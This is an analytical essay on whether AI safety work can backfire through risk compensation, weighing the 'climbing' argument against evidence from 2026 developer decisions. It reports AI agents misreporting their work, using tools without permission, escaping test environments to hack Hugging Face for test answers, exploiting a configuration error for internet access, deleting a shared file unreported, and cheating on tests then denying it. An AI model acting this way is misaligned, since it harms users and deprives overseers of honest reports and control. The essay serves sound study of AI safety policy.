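Premise 1 guarantees that there will be a first failure. By premise 3, safety measures raise the power we expect AI to have when that failure comes. By premise 2, we should then expect a worse world with the measures than without them, so by premise 4 we should not provide them.

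The premises are about expected damage, so they allow some later failures to be less harmful than earlier ones. If there are pillows and spikes at the foot of the cliff, a high fall onto pillows may do less damage than a low fall onto spikes, but high falls can still be worse on average. Similarly, a more powerful AI might help people build better protections, but this doesn't defeat the argument as long as later failures are worse on average.

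The argument depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Cappelen and colleagues suggest an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths or, for the climber, a fall to the ground that kills her. The climber definition doesn't fit their own story, since a fall from four feet would not kill her and so would not be a failure. They admit that the choice is delicate. Premise 1 is a bold prediction if the threshold is 10,000 deaths, but it is easy to be sure of if the threshold is much lower, because AI systems already go wrong in small ways every day.

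In a forum discussion, one reader asked whether the paper assumes its conclusion. It doesn't quite, because even if failure is certain, that alone doesn't make safety work harmful. But the argument does depend on failure being certain.

### More damage without more recklessness

In ordinary risk compensation, a developer with safer technology chooses a higher capability level. In this argument, capability can rise at the same pace with or without safety work. Suppose AI doubles in power every year whatever happens, and a failure would kill 10,000 people in the first year and twice as many each year after that. Without safety work, the AI fails in year two and kills 20,000 people. Safety work delays the failure until year five, when it kills 160,000. The developer followed the same plan in both cases, so the 140,000 extra deaths are due entirely to the AI being more powerful when it fails.

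The evidence that seat belts save lives therefore doesn't refute this argument about AI. Premise 3 is false of seat belts, because a car does not become heavier or faster the longer its driver goes without a crash.

Risk compensation can add to the effect. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025), a later paper on how humanity might survive advanced AI, argues that perfectly safe systems would not stay safe, because researchers would keep making them more powerful as long as they seemed safe. Developers might also give up a little control over a system for a large gain in power.

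### Surgery, aircraft and nuclear power

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne anticipate the objection that their argument proves too much. They reply that the argument doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments, labelling medicines, locking the front door or using checklists in aircraft maintenance, because none of these obviously makes later failures more harmful.

Surgery fits this answer less neatly than Cappelen and colleagues suggest. Sterile instruments helped surgeons attempt abdominal and chest operations that few had dared to try, but the worst result of a failed operation was still the patient's death, which surgery could already cause. They accept that such a limit would matter, because once a climber is high enough to die from a fall, another ten feet makes the fall no worse. They doubt that AI has such a limit, since a system might enslave and torture people instead of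 killing them. But if extinction is the worst realistic outcome, the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it. After that, postponing the failure gives people more time without making the failure worse.

Aircraft are a harder case. In a footnote, they concede that checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and so to more damaging crashes, but they say the benefits of mass air travel outweigh this harm. Some invented figures illustrate a simpler defence. Suppose 4 million people want to fly, and a crash kills everyone on board.

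| | Small aircraft | Large aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers on each flight | 20 | 400 |
| Chance of a crash per flight | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Flights needed | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected crashes | 20 | 0.01 |
| Expected deaths | 400 | 4 |

With large aircraft, the first crash comes later and is 20 times as deadly, which fits the argument. Yet expected deaths fall by 99%, even without counting the benefits of travel. The argument fails here because it is only about the first crash, and with small aircraft many others would follow. The severity of the first failure is a good guide to total harm only if that failure is also the last, or makes later ones much less likely. Cappelen and colleagues say they would worry more about a vehicle carrying millions of people, which makes sense, because a single crash could then kill more people than all the earlier ones combined.

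They are less sure about nuclear power. They say premises 2 and 3 don't apply to it at first sight, but they leave the question open for cases where one accident sets off others. Suppose better safety persuades a company to build six reactors side by side instead of one, and a bad enough accident would spread to all six. Such an accident would be six times as severe, so total expected harm falls only if it is less than a sixth as likely. The company would have to estimate both the severity and the likelihood, because the argument doesn't establish whether expected harm would rise or fall.

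A reactor also doesn't grow more powerful each year it runs safely, whereas AI developers keep replacing their systems with more powerful ones. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for AI than for a single reactor.

### Whether safety can stay ahead of danger

Cappelen and colleagues discuss three replies. Optimists deny that failure is certain, mitigators hope to limit the damage, and holists argue against judging safety work by the first failure alone.

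For an optimist, having fewer disasters is not enough. Fewer disasters mean a longer wait for the next one, which will then be worse. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles:

- **Bottlenecking:** safety measures depend on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or an off switch, and this limits how reliable they can be.
- **The perfection barrier:** safety requires precision, while damage doesn't. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again.
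- **Equilibrium fluctuation:** people may use powerful AI to make AI safer, so that protection and danger grow together, but danger will sometimes get ahead. Even if Superman is usually stronger than his enemy Lex Luthor, a temporary reversal is enough for disaster, and the later it comes, the worse the disaster.

Whether failure is certain depends on how its yearly probability changes. If the chance of failure in year t, given no earlier failure, is p<sub>t</sub>, the chance of never failing is

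(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>3</sub>) × …

With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of a failure is 63% within a century and almost 100% within a thousand years. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of ever failing is only about 2%. Bottlenecking matters because it would stop the yearly risk from falling towards zero.

Fallible safeguards can be fairly reliable in combination. If two independent checks each miss one dangerous system in 100, together they miss one in 10,000. However, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that many safety techniques may share the same weaknesses and so fail together. One such weakness is cost, since an expensive safeguard gives developers a reason to skip it. The organisation that runs the checks can also be at fault. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett,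 Graham and colleagues, 2026) examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and concludes that organisations can comply fully with their safety processes and still cause a catastrophe.

This is good evidence that the yearly risk will not reach zero, but whether failure is certain also depends on the length of the period. At a yearly risk of one in 10,000, the chance of a failure is about 26% over 3,000 years and 0.3% over 30. *AI Survival Stories*, which raises the same three obstacles, considers survival over thousands of years. Someone deciding whether to fund a safety project today may care more about the next few decades.

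The perfection barrier is also less of a problem for crude measures, such as declining to build a system, because they don't require precision. In a LessWrong thread about the climbing paper, one commenter objected that it overlooks a pause in AI development, the main measure that some safety advocates want. A pause keeps the climber where she is, so premise 3 is false of it. Cappelen and colleagues might agree, since they say their argument could support a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware.

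### Limiting the damage

A mitigator would put a safety net under the climber. For AI, this could mean confining a system to limit the harm it can do when it fails. If that works, a more powerful system won't necessarily cause a worse disaster, and premise 2 is false.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that rescue plans face the same obstacles. These plans also depend on fallible people, and harm is much easier to cause than to undo. A lapse in mitigation also does more damage when the system is more powerful.

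They add that mitigation may make very early and very late failures more likely, even if it leaves the average date the same. That raises the expected damage if harm grows at an increasing rate over time. Suppose the harm equals the square of the year in which the failure occurs. A failure that is certain to come in year five does 25 units of harm. If it is equally likely to come in year one or year nine, the average date is still year five, but the expected harm is 41 units.

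In their next example, someone fixes handles to the rock instead of handing the climber chalk. The handles make a fall less likely, and if she does slip, she can grab one to slow herself down. She will probably climb higher, but they concede that the handles could be a great idea, because the expected fall is less harmful even from a greater height.

Much AI safety work resembles the handles. Software that detects a system misbehaving and cuts off its access to other computers can make a disaster both less likely and smaller. The argument applies better to work that, like the chalk, mainly keeps a system running without trouble until it is more powerful. A critic of safety work therefore has to consider which kind each measure is closer to.

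### What happens after the first failure

Holists accept that safety work makes the first failure worse but deny that it makes the world worse overall. Cappelen and colleagues describe this as a challenge to premise 3, but it fits premise 2 better, because premise 2 connects the first failure with the state of the world.

Some holists think the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues call this a gamble, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. Other holists think a worse failure would teach people more, as a broken ankle teaches a climber more than a minor fall. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if giving the climber chalk is wrong on one climb, it is wrong on every later climb for the same reason.

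That answer works for a climber, who goes back to the ground after each fall. After a disaster, AI developers would still have their methods, staff and computers, so the next system could start from about the same level of capability. An early failure would then protect nobody from a later one unless it led people to stop or change course.

The third kind of holist says that the worst will happen anyway, so we should at least prevent the smaller disasters before it. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly but cuts total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000, and Cappelen and colleagues agree that this makes the rescue right. They add that the decision is less simple if losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. If the loss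 made each later attack half a percentage point less likely, expected deaths would be lower without the rescue.

*AI Survival Stories* applies this reasoning to AI. In one imagined case, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody steps in to stop further development, and some years later a more powerful system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. The paper gives two examples of accidents that did hold a technology back. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and Three Mile Island made it harder to build reactors although nobody was injured. But the paper notes that cars kill over a million people a year without being banned, and that none of these accidents has influenced a technology for anything like a thousand years.

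The paper's advice is milder than the climbing argument's conclusion. It accepts that preventing a particular accident may well be right, and recommends more work on using the accidents that do happen to build support for a ban.

Replying in *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred find the worry about lost warnings appealing but doubt that relying on accidents would work. A small accident might look like a glitch that engineers can fix, and a very large one might come too late. There might be no warning at all if a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough to succeed. They also doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come.

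Their best point against the climbing argument, made in passing, is that preventing minor accidents shows people how to prevent catastrophic ones. Climbers don't learn how to stop a fall by using chalk. If safety research teaches people how to control more powerful systems, it can reduce the danger from those systems as well as delay the first failure.

In their responses to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that making use of an accident is different from causing or allowing one, although their strategy might make accidents more likely. Rory Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that they have not shown that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. They reply that they never claimed to prove that alignment would fail. The illustrative estimates in *AI Survival Stories* put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 0.01% and about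 66%. A failure that kills 10,000 people is more likely than that, but these figures are still far from certainty.

### When failure is likely but not certain

Once failure is uncertain, safety work can prevent it as well as postpone it. Suppose safety work lowers the chance of failure from p to q but raises the number of deaths if it happens from L to M. Expected deaths change from p × L to q × M, so the work saves lives on average if

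M/L < p/q

If failure is certain either way, p/q is 1 and any increase in severity makes the work harmful, as in the original argument. The table shows a case where safety work raises the death toll of a failure from 20,000 to 30,000, and the offset comes entirely from this greater severity.

| Chance of failure without safety work | Chance with it | Expected deaths without it | Expected deaths with it | Offset |
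|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20,000 | 30,000 | no improvement to offset |
| 90% | 80% | 18,000 | 24,000 | 400% |
| 90% | 60% | 18,000 | 18,000 | 100% |
| 90% | 30% | 18,000 | 9,000 | 25% |

A failure with a 90% chance of happening is almost as certain as the climber's fall, but safety work is still worthwhile if it brings that chance below 60%. Work that lowers the chance only slightly does more harm than good.

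The calculation is less favourable if the later failure could be extinction. With about 8 billion lives at stake, even a very small increase in the chance of extinction would outweigh the 18,000 deaths expected from an early disaster. The case for safety work then depends mainly on whether it makes extinction more likely, which depends on what people do after an early disaster.

Suppose safety work cuts the chance of an early disaster from 90% to 30%. If the disaster happens, people may permanently stop developing AI. If they don't stop, they eventually build a system that could cause extinction. Safety work makes them more likely to build that system, so it has to make the system safer by enough to compensate.

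| Chance that an early disaster stops development | Chance of reaching the final system without safety work | Chance with it | Cut in the final system's risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 97% | 6% |
| 50% | 55% | 85% | 35% |
| 100% | 10% | 70% | 86% |

The climbing argument depends on something close to the bottom row, where safety work does nothing for the final system. Sterri and Skjelbred's point about learning from minor accidents is a reason to expect the final risk to fall at least somewhat. As for the chance of stopping, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that a limited disaster would not by itself change the race between developers, and could speed it up if they trust their own systems more than their rivals'. It would help only if it were severe enough to make governments change what developers stand to gain or lose, for example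 by making them liable for the harm. If that is right, the top row is closer to the truth, and safety work needs to make the final system only slightly safer to be worth doing.

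## Whether AI developers are holding back, and what safety work changes

Risk compensation requires a developer to change its plans in response to safety work, but the climbing argument works even if none does. A company that already builds the most capable system it can and sells it to everyone who will pay can't do more of either when the system becomes safer, which is why offsetting stops at the ceiling in Trammell's model.

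The amount of restraint limits the offset even if nobody can predict how a company will respond. In that model, a company cancels a doubling of safety work only by doubling its capability level. Suppose the ceiling is C = 3 and safety work doubles from S = 6 to S = 12. For a company that stays at C = 2.7, the chance of survival would rise from 64% to 80%. Going to the ceiling would still leave it at 78%, so offsetting could undo little of the gain. A company at C = 0.9 starts with an 86% chance of survival, and the same research could backfire there, because going to the ceiling would cut that chance to 78%.

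When Trammell published his essay in 2024, a commenter saw no "meaningful restraint" among AI developers and thought there might never be any. Companies might go at nearly full speed until they succeeded or caused a disaster, in which case safety work would be straightforwardly good. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, when even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. But he expected more restraint later, and events in 2026 offer a test of that prediction.

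### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but worse in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

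Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. It shows that concern about harm can stop the release of a finished model, but it is weaker evidence that fear of catastrophe can, because an assistant that misreports its work and uses services without permission is also a bad product. A company with no fear of catastrophe might have withheld it to avoid angering customers.

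The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have appeared. If the value of the best available system doubled every year (an invented rate), eliminating a seven-week delay would raise a company's capability level by about 10%. That would be enough to cancel a small safety improvement but far too little to cancel a large one. The estimate leaves out any systems OpenAI decided not to build, which outsiders cannot count.

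OpenAI held back one model while releasing others quickly. It had launched GPT-6 Astra and two further models, Sol and Luna, that same September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

According to Zeff, OpenAI next planned to work on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable. This fits the argument about risk compensation rather well. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, but whether the safety work raised or lowered the danger depends on what the company would have done without it. The work brought a powerful system to the public sooner if OpenAI would otherwise have kept waiting. But if pressure from rivals would have made it release something like GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, the work spared the public a more deceptive model.

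### Pauses that may or may not be restraint

A slow release or a halted training run counts as restraint only if concern about danger caused it, and several of OpenAI's other slowdowns in 2026 had more than one possible cause.

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for reaching a desired result. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to strengthen its safeguards first. The company also moved resources to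 safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

OpenAI's own explanation, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, mentions the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra, then unreleased, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company postponed a gain in capability after seeing the danger grow, which is the kind of restraint Trammell expected. But TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* points out that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate at the time, so politics may have played a part. The company's motive may not matter much for predicting an offset. If politicians threaten a company because its agents are dangerous, safer agents will reduce that threat, just as they would reduce the company's own fear, and let it speed up.

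OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. It suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and fixed the gap, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. In this case safety work made the company more cautious, because without the monitors it might not have known anything was wrong.

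Other limits had little to do with the developer's caution. In June the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). Making that model safer would have widened the release only if officials had relaxed their request. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) attributes this to a shortage of computing power, so it is probably not a sign of restraint.

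Siddiqui also reports that at a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a pause coordinated with rival companies. That month Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But a company can run at its ceiling while asking for a rule that would also bind its rivals, and if it fears losing a race, asking may be the most it is willing to do.

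### When safeguards permit a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes the release of a dangerous model depend on its safeguards. Under this policy, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold for a dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches the next threshold, Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists similar commitments by other developers to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready.

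Such a promise holds back a company that lacks safeguards, but it also lets the company go ahead when its safeguards improve. If a company accepted a fixed level of risk and always went right up to it, it would use every safety improvement to raise its capability level, and f would be −1. OpenAI's policy is looser, because "sufficiently" doesn't set a numerical limit and the company's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the policy. A good safeguard might also reduce the risk well below the level the company would have accepted.

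Some of OpenAI's public statements come close to the third premise of the argument against safety work, that developers go further when safety work eases their fear. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, presents this as an advantage in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), writing that safety "is what allows progress to go further and benefit more people." EconoTimes reports that OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, that stricter requirements for evidence slow its releases but give it more confidence to proceed.

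In December OpenAI proposed that all the leading developers accept limits on capability, which would rise as confidence in safety grew. It argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Under that plan, safety work that increased confidence would allow developers to build more capable AI. None of these statements gives the size of the response, and a company has commercial reasons to say that safety and progress support each other. But it would be odd to assume that f is zero given these statements.

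GPT-6.2 Astra is the best example of a release that safeguards made possible. OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity, so the company's policy would have forbidden its release without safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is a milder example. Anthropic released this mid-range model on the day that news of GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation broke. Its hacking ability was close to that of Anthropic's stronger models, and *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), an article for a Chinese business news outlet, reports that Anthropic gave it the cybersecurity safeguards built for those models. Having those safeguards already may have made the decision easier, though Anthropic might have released the model anyway. Anthropic also said that a task could cost up to 30% less with the new model, which would encourage people to use it more even if it were no safer.

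### How much developers differ

Nearly all of these cases involve OpenAI, which may be unusual among AI developers. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a wider comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

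| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The cheating rates in the table don't reliably show which companies are more cautious. A company that sells an agent that cheats in half of its runs either didn't know about the cheating or didn't consider it a reason to wait. But a low rate can come from better training methods as well as from a stricter standard for release. The rates for Google's models differ by a factor of almost eight, so a company's general attitude to danger can't be the whole explanation. Cheating on ordinary tasks is also a poor measure of the risk of catastrophe.

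The tracker covers released models, so it has no result for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have withheld a model that cheated less than some its rivals were selling. If so, the same safety technique might let a strict company release a new model sooner, but would simply improve a model that a lax company was going to sell anyway.

Users, as well as developers, can respond to safety improvements. A business that switches from an agent that cheats in 8.0% of runs to one that cheats in 0.8% could assign ten times as many tasks before the number of cheats returned to its old level. A public ranking makes this response more likely, because customers can use it to see which agents they can trust with more work.

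### The example of human feedback

Trammell suggests that risk compensation may already have happened with training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. If nothing else changes, this training makes the model more reliable. But he thinks it may also have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would have.

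In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed a different possibility, that research on human feedback had helped companies build more advanced systems. That would be a direct capability gain, not risk compensation. Evidence that human feedback made chatbots more useful is therefore relevant to this possibility, but it doesn't show that anyone took more risk.

Trammell offers no data for his suggestion. To support it, someone would have to find a company that had a capable model ready, withheld it because it seemed unsafe, and released it after human feedback fixed the problem. Even then, the company might have been waiting for commercial reasons, since a chatbot that insults people or ignores their instructions is hard to sell.

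Human feedback can also falsely reassure a company. People reward answers that look right to them, so a model can learn to give wrong answers that look right.

### Which kinds of safety work are most exposed

James Hedlund expected little risk compensation where people don't notice a safety measure, aren't affected by it, have nothing to gain by changing their behaviour or aren't free to do so. His conditions suggest that AI developers are much more likely to offset some kinds of safety work than others. The last column of the table is a judgement based on that reasoning, since nobody has measured these offsets.

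| Kind of work | What the developer notices | Likely exposure to offset |
|---|---|---|
| Making systems reliable | A model passes a test that it used to fail | High if that failure was delaying the release, low if the company would have released the model anyway |
| Testing for danger | A good or a bad result | Depends on the result and on what the company would have done without it |
| Limiting damage inside the company | Accidents cost it less | Fairly high, because it can run systems that it doesn't fully trust |
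| Limiting damage outside the company | Often very little | Low, unless the company starts to rely on other people's defences |

The risk compensation argument applies most strongly to work on reliability, because companies hold models back for being unreliable. A way to make agents ask permission before they act would remove one of the two faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. The fix would have less effect on release decisions where the same fault didn't stop a release, as may be true of some of the models that often cheat.

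OpenAI's Control Room system limits damage inside the company. EconoTimes reports that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. This should make an escape less harmful, but it may also make OpenAI more willing to experiment with models that might try to escape. OpenAI already has teams of its models try to break out of their test environments to find out whether the barriers work. Such experiments produce useful knowledge, so they would have some value even if their added risk offset the safety benefit of Control Room.

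Safety measures outside an AI company give the developer less reason to change its plans. Lehane's article endorses a California bill that would require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders under federal standards. Screening makes it harder to produce a biological weapon, whichever AI model the attacker used. It doesn't help any model pass a safety review, and most of the people it protects have no say in what AI companies release.

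### How a test can make a developer more or less cautious

A test affects safety only by changing what the developer believes about a system, and therefore what the developer does next. Suppose a new system is equally likely to carry a 2% or an 18% risk of catastrophe, an average of 10%. One company deploys a system if it thinks the risk is below 12%, and a stricter company deploys only below 5%. The table gives each company's overall chance of causing a catastrophe.

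| Company | No test | A perfect test | A test that misses half of the dangerous systems, but that the company trusts completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys below 12% | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Deploys below 5% | 0% | 1% | 5.5% |

Without a test, the lax company deploys the system and the strict one doesn't. A perfect test makes the lax company more cautious, because it now holds back the dangerous systems, and the strict company less cautious, because it now deploys the safer ones. Even the faulty test helps at the lax company, where it catches some dangerous systems that would otherwise have been deployed. It does the most harm in the table at the strict company, which goes from no risk to a 5.5% risk that it believes is only 1.5%.

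So testing does the most good when a company would have released its system untested, and false reassurance is most dangerous when the company would otherwise have held the system back. The strict company may still be right to use a perfect test, since a useful system could be worth a 2% risk. But someone who only wants to prevent catastrophe would want to know which kind of company will see the results.

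Tests often uncovered danger in 2026. GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's own tests, and Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British safety evaluation which found that agents powered by the two companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online. The commenter on Trammell's essay had this sort of work in mind when he argued that much technical safety research helps people agree on how large the danger is. Trammell replied that, if so, concern about risk compensation was a reason to keep it focused on that.

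Tests can also miss a lot. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models a set of hacking tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. A developer that checks for cheating by asking the model would therefore often get a false answer.

Earlier audits found little cheating on one widely used set of hacking tasks. One found it in 0.3% of test records, and another in 3.4% of successful attempts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that when researchers at the security company Dreadnode went through the records one by one, they found cheating in 37.1% of successes. The three audits covered different models and didn't all count the same thing, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a developer that relied on the first two would have been badly misled about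 how its agents behave. On the other hand, cheating might make a developer more careful, because a model that looks up the answers seems better at hacking than it is.

Some developers acknowledge the problem. According to 吕, Anthropic said when it released Sonnet 5.5 that no set of tests reliably catches every way a model can fail. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to document the safety of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs before continuing them. It also concedes that such documents are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. A company that takes these warnings seriously will deploy less in response to a good result, so it will lose less if the result is wrong.

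### What it would take to measure the response

Leonard Evans's formula can be rearranged to give the feedback parameter directly:

f = ΔS<sub>Act</sub>/ΔS<sub>Eng</sub> − 1

For AI, ΔS<sub>Eng</sub> is how much a safety improvement would reduce harm if companies released the same systems to the same people. Researchers could estimate it for common failures by testing one model with and without a safeguard. ΔS<sub>Act</sub> is much harder to estimate because it compares the harm that occurs with the harm that would have occurred without the improvement, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

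Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks and cause 8 harmful accidents per thousand tasks. A new safeguard halves the rate, and a year later the agents are carrying out 1.5 million tasks, so accidents have fallen from 8,000 to 6,000. These figures alone don't determine f, because it depends on why the company expanded. If it expanded only because it had the safeguard, engineers would have expected 4,000 fewer accidents and got 2,000, so f is −0.5. If demand would have raised the number of tasks to 1.5 million anyway, there would have been 12,000 accidents without the safeguard. The safeguard then prevented 6,000, as the engineers would have expected, and f is zero.

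The cases from 2026 are even less conclusive. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and then released GPT-6.2 Astra, but it has not published what it would have released without them. Accident counts can also mislead. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments. That total doesn't show the number of escapes per test, and a company that monitors its models more closely will find more escapes even if the models behave no worse.

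Better data would have to separate the effect of safety from everything else that speeds up a release:

- **Plans recorded in advance.** Before a safety result arrives, a company could write down what it will release if the result is good and what it will release if it is bad. An auditor could later compare those plans with what the company did.
- **Safeguards introduced at different times.** A company could choose at random which groups of customers get a safeguard first, and compare how much work each group gives its agents. This would resemble the comparison of American states that passed seat belt laws in different years.
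- **Reasons for each delay.** A dated record would distinguish fear of harm from a shortage of computing power, a request from the government or a product that didn't work.
- **Repeated independent tests.** Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Results for withheld models as well as released ones would show what a company's standards had kept from the public.

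The random comparison would measure how customers respond, but it couldn't show whether the company responds by building a more capable model. To study that, researchers would have to compare the few companies at the frontier, which watch one another's releases. Those companies may also take a year or more to respond, and by then the models, the competition and the law will all have changed.

Even a good estimate for everyday accidents might not apply to a catastrophe. A company that has made its agents cheat less may have had few plans on hold because of cheating. But if it believed it had solved the problem of controlling a far more capable system, it might start projects it had never dared to before.
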